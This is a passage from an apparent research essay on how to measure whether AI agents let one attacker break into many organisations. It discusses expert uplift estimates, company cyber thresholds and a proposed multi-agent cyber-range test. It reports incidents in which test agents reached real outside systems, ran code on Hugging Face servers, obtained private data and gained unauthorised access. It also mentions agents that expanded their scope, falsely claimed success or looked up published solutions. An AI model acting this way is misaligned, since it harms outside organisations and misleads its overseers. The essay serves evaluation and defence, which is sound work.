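| Best AI of October 2025 | 12 | 215 | 1.3 |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | 18 | 250 | 2.2 |

The last column is approximate because the study calculates volume uplift from averages rather than most likely values. Most of the growth comes from new groups. Each group makes only 8% more attempts with 2025 AI and 25% more with the stronger AI. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios.

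Those increases look small next to the campaigns of 2026. The PaperCut attacker entered 440 installations in about 31 hours, more than twice the 200 companies that a ten-person ransomware group was assumed to attempt in a year. The comparison is partly unfair, because the group's attempts include days of work inside many of the victims' networks. But an estimate of attempts is hard to use if an attempt can mean either a few seconds of running a script or ten days of a person's work.

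The estimated fall in espionage is weak evidence about real spies, since no human experts produced the estimate. For eight of the nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five kinds of security specialist. These simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would create extra work for elite state hackers and sometimes mislead them.

The other cause was statistical. The estimates without AI had a long upper tail, which the simulated experts often replaced with a narrower, more even range. For quantities such as attempts, the study calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely number of attempts is 10, a range of 1 to 40 gives an average of 13.5, while a range of 7 to 13 gives 10. The average falls by about a quarter even though the most likely number stays the same.

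Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign suggests the opposite, but it can't replace the estimate because it gives no figure for what the group could do without AI.

### From benchmark scores to attempts

Nine of the 43 human experts invited made estimates for the ransomware scenario. For the number of attempts per year, the researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from bug-bounty programmes. They asked the experts to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. For each task, the experts gave a best guess of how many attempts a group would make, the lowest and highest plausible numbers, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

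Placing a real AI on this scale required another approximation. One system had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as if it could solve those 14 and nothing harder.

The link between the tasks and the number of attempts is the weakest. BountyBench tests whether an AI can deal with a flaw in one program. Murray and colleagues chose it because its tasks resemble the early steps of an attack, which they expected to correlate with the number of attempts. Experts who predicted many more attempts argued that finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes most of a group's time. Others doubted that a group would want to attack so many companies, because doing so could attract attention. The simulated experts also pointed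 out that people have to check an AI's output, which limits how much work can run in parallel.

BountyBench scores can't settle these disagreements, because the benchmark doesn't measure a criminal's appetite for risk or the time spent checking results. Two experts who agree completely about what an AI can do could still estimate very different numbers of attempts.

Experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of actors or attempts, than about chances of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attempts has no upper limit. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Scores from cyber ranges such as The Last Ones could improve estimates of the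 chance of success, but not of the number of attempts.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI, but note that these are expensive and sometimes impossible to run. The explicit structure of their risk model is still useful because it shows which number a better test should measure.

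### Twice the attempts, the same harm

An invented example shows why neither attempts nor success rates are enough alone. Ten groups each attack 100 companies a year without AI, and then start to use agents:

| | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10% | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Agents, less reliable | 200 | 5% | $500,000 | $50 million |
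| Agents, equally reliable | 200 | 10% | $500,000 | $100 million |
| Agents, equally reliable but shallower | 200 | 10% | $250,000 | $50 million |

In the second row, the groups make twice as many attempts and succeed half as often, so they break into the same number of companies. A tester who measured only the success rate would conclude that agents had made the groups half as dangerous, while one who counted only attempts would conclude that the danger had doubled. In the last row, the groups break into twice as many companies but do half as much damage in each, which might happen if nobody has time to follow up on each break-in.

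The factors also affect each other. As attempts increase, the easy targets run out first, which lowers the chance of success. More successes also leave the operator less attention for each one, which can reduce the damage per success. A modeller who doubles the attempts but holds the other factors fixed will probably overestimate the harm. Expected harm also doesn't show how much the harm varies from year to year. If all the attempts rely on one flaw, they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes years with very little or very great harm more likely.

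Throughput per operator is the wrong measure of scale for some attacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers develop worms similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed or locked data on computers around the world in 2017. An attacker might release only one such worm in a year, so almost all of its scale would come from the damage per success. AI would add to the risk mainly by allowing more people to build one.

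### Company thresholds

Murray and colleagues cite the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of safety rules that set thresholds for what a model can do and use evaluations to check whether the model has reached them. AI companies' safety rules generally don't calculate expected harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Under the framework's 2025 definition, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

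In a later explanation of High, OpenAI referred to models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could fit that description by breaking into a single company. The earlier version could therefore lead to a test of how much an operation can grow, and the later one to a test of how hard a target the model can break into.

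In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Acting before the evidence is conclusive makes sense for a dangerous capability. But if the evaluations use one target at a time, experts still have to guess how the results would carry over to hundreds of targets.

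Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already changing its rules that month. OpenAI could use the rewrite to define "scaling" in terms of targets, operators and time.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closer to a risk model. A model would reach its cyber threshold by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, so the company would need at least a rough estimate of that number to apply the threshold strictly. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation, but set no formal threshold for them.

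A fixed threshold, such as 50 organisations entered per day, would be easier to apply but might become outdated. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that new weaknesses keep appearing while defenders fix old ones, and that an advanced capability may later become common defensive practice. The same agents could enter 50 organisations a day this year but only five a day once those organisations install updates faster. A threshold that compared agents with conventional tools on the same targets would be less sensitive to such changes.

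### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that they must assess and mitigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it does this.

"Large-scale" could describe one large attack or many small ones. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* argues that company frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm, whereas cybercrime damage comes from many separate incidents. GovAI thinks the code's wording could cover both.

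Which reading a company adopts could determine whether it tests for scale at all. If agents helped criminals break into 2,000 small companies, costing each one $50,000, the total would be $100 million, but no single incident would look like a catastrophe. Under the narrow reading, a company could test its model against one hard target and consider the risk assessed. Under the broad reading, it would also need to know how many easy targets an operator could reach. The word "sophisticated" leaves some doubt about the broad reading, since many of those 2,000 break-ins might be simple.

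### Scale as a separate capability

A 2026 study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents separates scale from hacking skill more clearly than these thresholds do. It defines these agents as future AI systems that could run attacks for weeks or months without human supervision, at a level that would otherwise take at least ten experienced hackers and up to $1 million.

Such a system would need both offensive and operational capabilities. Offensive capabilities are hacking skills, such as getting into a well-defended network, moving through it and staying hidden. Operational capabilities keep a campaign running and let it grow. They include setting up servers, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating many agent instances and avoiding shutdown.

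A model that hacks well but loses track of its other copies may never attack many more than a few targets. A mediocre hacker may still be dangerous if each attempt is cheap and failure has no consequences, so the study treats cost per success as a warning sign alongside skill.

The study's forecast shows how little direct evidence there is about the operational side. It estimates when AI models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate. Progress on software tasks, which stand in for some of the operational abilities, gives a date in late 2028, and progress on hacking tasks gives spring 2030. The study presents these dates as a rough sketch. They are based on results from models released in 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

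The length of the tasks an agent can complete is also a poor measure of how many targets one operator can attack at once. An agent that can work alone for a month needs little supervision, but the tests don't show whether a hundred such agents can work at the same time without duplicating effort or exposing each other. The study acknowledges that its task sets leave out coordination between agents.

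A threshold of full autonomy would also exclude most of the attacks that have already happened. People chose the goals and arranged the servers in the PaperCut and website campaigns, so a company that waited for full autonomy before adding safeguards would act too late to prevent similar campaigns. But an agent that spent six months hidden in one ministry could meet the definition while attacking only one target.

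## How a many-target test could be built

A test could measure throughput directly by giving one operator a list of simulated organisations, a fixed number of AI agents and a time limit, then counting how many organisations the operator got into and how far into each. Nobody has published such a test. Lin and colleagues argued that live contests between agents and people miss the most important added risk, the speed gained by running many capable agents at once. But their own test on the university network did not compare different numbers of agents.

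The simulated networks, the scoring and the AI defenders come from published studies. Nobody has tried combining them as proposed here, with these numbers of agents and operators and this session length.

### Forty organisations that differ

The test needs about 40 simulated organisations on an isolated network, each with about 20 hosts. They should differ in software, layout and defences. Building them by hand would take a lot of skilled work. Liu and colleagues had six senior security experts help build their eight networks and 15 web applications.

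*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this. Its agents first attack individual vulnerable programs and record what access each one gives. The system then joins compatible programs into chains of three, so that control of one host lets an attacker reach the next. Finally, an agent attacks each network, and the system keeps only those where the agent reaches the end of the chain. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. Each network kept took about 26 minutes of processing time, not counting the earlier work on individual programs, so 40 networks would take about 17 hours.

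These networks have no Windows domains, so a test on them can't measure whether an agent would gain domain administrator access, the marker of depth in the PaperCut campaign. Every attack also follows a single straight path. Skandylas and Asplund (2026) get more variety in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* by having software work out every valid network that fits a specification. They released 100,000 networks, but their generator supports only two basic layouts, so many of the networks are probably quite alike.

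It is still unclear whether generated networks resemble real ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that they may be structurally correct but limited in substance. Jiang and colleagues audited 150 of their networks and found that the original flaw still worked as it should in 97% of them. That doesn't show that a real company's network would be built that way. A tester could include a few hand-built organisations and check whether operators do about as well on them as on the generated ones.

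RangeFactory's filter also means that every network has a known way in, unlike most lists of real targets. Half of the 40 organisations could therefore be copies with the planted flaw repaired. The candidates the filter rejected would be a poor substitute, because a second model completed 12 of the 150 that researchers tried it on. *Cybersecurity AI* recommends environments with a known inventory of weaknesses, so that a tester can tell whether the agent missed a weakness or found it but failed to exploit it. Even a repaired copy may have a way in that nobody planned, so the scoring has to cover unplanned routes too.

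Including both vulnerable and repaired organisations lets the tester estimate throughput for lists with a different mix. Suppose an agent spends 60 minutes on each vulnerable organisation and gets into 60% of them, and spends 110 minutes on each repaired one before giving up. If the list is split evenly, it averages one break-in every 4.7 hours. If only 10% of the list were vulnerable, it would need about 29 hours per break-in. If it gave up on repaired organisations after 20 minutes, it would need under seven hours, so the time agents spend on failures can matter as much as their success rate.

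Operators should get only a list of addresses, because extra information changes the results a lot. Kimi-K3, the best model Jiang and colleagues tested, completed 56% of the networks when they gave it the necessary passwords and told it which services and known flaws to expect. It completed 15% when they gave it only an address and a goal.

### Four sessions per operator

Each operator would work four three-hour sessions, using no agents in one, a single agent in another, five in another and 20 in another. The session with no agents would be the control. Operators would have the same conventional tools in every session, so that the agents are the only addition.

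Operators would remember organisations they had already attacked, so each operator needs four different sets of 40. If the sets share no templates (basic designs from which the tester makes several variants), the tester needs 40 templates to make the 160 organisations. The tester should use every set equally often with each number of agents, because an easy set could otherwise make one number of agents look more effective than it is. The tester should also vary the order of the sessions, since people improve with practice.

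Three hours is short, but a longer session would need a longer list. In the networks Liu and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 took an average of 85 minutes per attempt. At that speed, 20 agents that never had to wait for the operator would get through about 42 organisations in three hours and 113 in an eight-hour day. In the longer session, a list of 40 would run out after about three hours, and throughput would appear to level off.

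The drawback is that a single agent would attempt only about two organisations per session, so the tester would need many sessions to measure its success rate. Harder networks would also need a different schedule. The faster of the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range took a median of about 15 hours, so a test with 40 networks like that would have to run for days, with the operator present only part of the time.

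All sessions should have the same limit on computing costs, set high enough for 20 agents. An average attempt by GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens, so 42 attempts would use about 1.6 billion. A single agent would use about 80 million in a session. With a much lower limit, the 20 agents would run out of tokens, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the operator couldn't keep up. Real attackers have budgets, so the results should also include the cost per organisation entered.

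### What to record

Some of the outputs have published precedents. Jiang and colleagues put a hidden objective on each of the three vulnerable hosts in a network, so a single run gives stage counts. Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 74% of runs, the second in 64% and the third in 56%. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the best precedent for measuring detections, because it compares an AI attacker's runs on the same networks with and without AI defenders. It also reports that agents expanded the scope of their work, and a many-target test should count such cases.

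| Output | How to measure it | Closest published method |
|---|---|---|
| Stage counts | Markers for first access, full control of a host and domain administrator access | Liu and colleagues checked for marker files on each host |
| Targets per operator hour | Organisations that reach each stage, divided by the length of the session | None |
| Intervention minutes | Time the operator spends on each agent's work, from screen recordings | Experiments with robot operators |
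| False claims | Claimed successes without the matching marker | Lin and colleagues judged every submission |
| Out-of-scope actions | Contact with ten extra organisations that the instructions forbid | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described cases |
| Detections | Time of the first alert at each organisation, and of any response | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran AI defenders |
| Throughput curve | Targets per operator hour with 0, 1, 5 and 20 agents | None |

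The hours in targets per operator hour should cover the whole session, including time the operator spends waiting. Intervention minutes then show how much of that time was spare. An operator who enters six organisations in three hours but is busy for only 40 minutes could probably have run more agents.

The ten forbidden organisations test whether agents repeat the mistake PaperCut's agents made when they entered victims in countries on the attacker's exclusion list. These organisations should look as attractive as the permitted ones, because an agent that ignores ten dull targets may still attack an interesting one.

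Testers also need a rule for counting refusals. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue, while Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Leaving refusals out is better for estimating what a model could do without safeguards, while counting them as failures is better for estimating what an attacker would get from the model as sold. A many-target test should report refusals separately so that readers can apply either rule.

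### What the shape of the curve would mean

Suppose agents work alone for 85 minutes per organisation and get into three in ten. The supervision formulas then give different curves depending on how much of the operator's time each organisation takes. The last column is an invented case in which 20 agents are too many to manage:

| Agents | Entered per hour, 4 operator minutes each | Entered per hour, 10 operator minutes each | Entered per hour, too many to manage |
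|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

At four minutes each, the curve is almost straight. The operator still has time to spare, so the attacker's budget for agents limits the number of victims. Extending the line to 100 agents would be a mistake, because with these times the operator is fully occupied at about 22, just beyond the range of the test. The intervention minutes would show that the operator was already busy for about 90% of the session.

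At ten minutes each, the curve flattens because the operator is fully occupied at between nine and ten agents. A curve can also flatten because the target list runs out or an AI provider limits the account's use. Records of why agents were idle would show the cause, which matters for predicting how the next model will affect throughput. If the operator's attention is the limit, a model that needs less checking would raise throughput even if it were no better at breaking in.

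If the curve falls, extra agents are reducing the total. The operator might lose track and approve bad steps, or the agents might set off so many alerts that defenders shut them out. An attacker who noticed this would use fewer agents, so the highest point on the curve is the best guide to the danger. Sessions with 1, 5 and 20 agents might miss that point, since throughput could peak at 12. If 20 agents do worse than 5, or only slightly better, the tester should add sessions with 10.

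The session with no agents provides the baseline. If operators enter 1.5 organisations an hour with conventional tools, an operator who enters 1.8 with 20 agents is only 20% faster. The tester should plot the same curve for domain administrator access.

### Why 40 organisations may count as 14

Forty organisations are enough for a precise result only if they are really different. Suppose the tester makes them from 10 templates, with four variants of each, and the outcomes for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.6. The correlation formula used earlier for the spread of results also gives the loss of information, which statisticians call the design effect:

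design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8

The 40 organisations carry as much information as about 14 independent ones (40 / 2.8). If the success rate were 30%, a tester who treated all 40 as independent would report a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 24.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests, where several questions about one passage tend to go right or wrong together. Making more variants barely helps, but making more templates does:

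| Templates | Variants of each | Organisations | Equivalent independent organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

With a correlation of 0.6, ten templates count as at most about 17 independent organisations (10 / 0.6), however many variants the tester makes.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this problem by treating only their 287 attack chains as independent, although they placed each chain in four networks of different sizes, for 1,148 networks in total. A cautious method then gave a margin of error of 8 percentage points, twice the margin for 1,148 independent networks. The same method would give a margin of 43 points for ten templates. Even 287 may overstate the number of independent chains, because each vulnerable program appears in about four places on average, so different chains often share a flaw.

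The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption. A pilot test would have to measure it, and it depends on what the variants change. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, each model's success fell by only about 10 points from the smallest to the largest networks, although the agents took over 70% longer. Attacks on variants that differ only in size are therefore likely to succeed or fail together. Changing the flaw or the defences should lower the correlation more.

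Some similarity between targets is worth keeping, though, because real lists contain organisations with the same software, and a method that works at one can be reused at the others. A list of 40 completely different organisations would hide that advantage. Twenty templates with two variants each would be a reasonable compromise.

Results also vary too much between sessions for a single session to identify the shape of the curve. If each target takes four minutes of the operator's time, 20 agents would enter about 12 organisations in three hours. If each takes ten minutes, they would enter about five. But with ten templates and a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation in the first case is nearly five, so a session with seven or eight entries could fit either case.

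Operators are another source of correlation, because one person's skill affects all 40 outcomes in a session. Twelve operators would be about as many as in the robot experiments, but few by statistical standards. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction for correlation within groups. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues against the usual error bars in small tests. The alternatives it considers include a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly, which would probably suit a test with 12 operators better.

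### Computing costs and human operators

Running enough machines is no longer a serious obstacle. Forty organisations with 20 hosts each need 800 hosts. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that runs over 380,000 sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once on about 160 machines. One machine can hold up to 800 microVMs (small virtual machines) or 3,200 containers. Containers use fewer resources but share the core of the host's operating system, so Huang and colleagues recommend microVMs for security tasks. Simulated Windows networks would need full virtual machines, which use more resources, so a session might take several physical machines instead of one.

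Other developers have similar capacity. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that supports up to 10,000 isolated environments in parallel, slightly more than the 9,600 hosts that 12 simultaneous sessions would need. However, both platforms were built mainly to give each agent its own environment, while the hosts in a simulated company have to communicate. Connecting the hosts while keeping them isolated from outside systems is probably harder than running enough of them.

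Tokens cost more than machines, but still not very much. AISI's tests with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85 per 100 million tokens. At that price, a session with 20 agents would cost about $1,300, and the attacking agents for all 12 operators would cost about $21,000. AI defenders could cost much more, because they would work in every session, including the control. One defender at each of 40 organisations, using tokens at the same rate as an attacker, would bring the total cost of defence to about $130,000. Defenders that stay inactive until ordinary security software raises an alert would be cheaper.

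AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. It could save money on templates that agents always or never beat. The tester would have to apply it to whole templates, because repeated success against four similar variants can make the results look more certain than they are.

Human operators are harder to scale up. Twelve people working four sessions each need 144 hours in total, plus training. The test also needs both novices and experts, since AI seems to help them to different degrees. Participants don't risk arrest, so they may take chances that a criminal would avoid. The tester could pay them for each organisation entered and deduct money for each detection, but this wouldn't reproduce the fear of prison.

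A script could replace the human operator in most sessions. It would answer each agent after a delay taken from recordings of real operators, and would approve or reject requests about as often as they did. Testers could then easily try many different numbers of agents. But the script would not reproduce lapses from forgetfulness or fatigue unless testers programmed them in, and such lapses caused most of the waiting in one of the drone experiments. Testers would still need some sessions with people to check the script's predictions.

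### Defenders who share warnings

A defended organisation can be much harder to attack. In two of the networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, one with six hosts and one with 30, the most effective defence cut the attacker's score from 100% to zero. In a more complex company network, the defender made the attacker three times slower and reduced host losses by 45%.

The test should record when defenders remove an intruder as well as when they first notice one, because noticing an attack early isn't enough to stop it. In the same company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one but still lost 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

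These defenders protected one organisation at a time. In a real campaign, the first victim can warn the others, or a security company can spot the same attack at several customers. The closest published work compares independent defenders on each host with one defender that controls every host in a network. A many-target test could extend this by running some sessions with isolated defenders and others in which any defender that finds an attack sends details of the attack to all 40 organisations an hour later.

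Running more agents could help or hurt the attacker. With 20 agents, 20 attacks are already under way when the first warning arrives, while a single agent may still be on its first target. But more simultaneous attacks make early detection more likely. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of discovery in the first hour, the chance that at least one defender notices is 5% with one agent, 23% with five and 64% with 20. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly warnings arrive and whether they help organisations that use different software.

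Warnings also weaken the statistics, because what happens at one organisation then affects the others. Each session is then closer to a single observation, so measuring the effect of warnings would take many more sessions than measuring success against isolated organisations. A scripted operator would be especially useful for measuring this effect.

### Keeping agents inside the test

In 2026, agents in several tests acted against real outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained limited private data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs,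 and found no resulting real-world harm. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

A many-target test should therefore have no internet connection, and someone with authority to stop it should watch it live. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into limits on the agent's tools, its access to the host machine and its network connections, and this test would need strict limits on all three. Near-impossible tasks seem to have contributed to both AISI's and OpenAI's incidents, and half the organisations on this test's list have no known way in, so agents should have explicit permission to give up on a target and move on.

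### What to publish

Some of the results could help attackers. To run 20 agents well, the tester has to build software that assigns targets, tracks progress and shows the operator which agent needs attention. Building that kind of software was the hardest part of the work for the 2025 espionage group. Criminals could also use a table of cost per break-in for each model to decide which one to buy.

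Researchers have handled similar risks differently. Liu and colleagues released their networks and testing software openly, so anyone can check or extend the work. Jiang and colleagues keep attack instructions and full records of the agents' actions separate from the test materials and release them only for research, under controls. The stricter approach seems better for a many-target test, because the test's records would show how to run a whole campaign. Keeping the networks private also protects later tests, because agents can look up published solutions or learn them in training. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up such solutions.

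The tester could publish the stage counts, the intervention minutes and the shape of the curve without naming the models or releasing the software. It could give the full results to AI developers and government institutes. Because outsiders would have to trust the tester's scoring, an independent group should rerun a few sessions with its own operators and some organisations the original tester has never seen.
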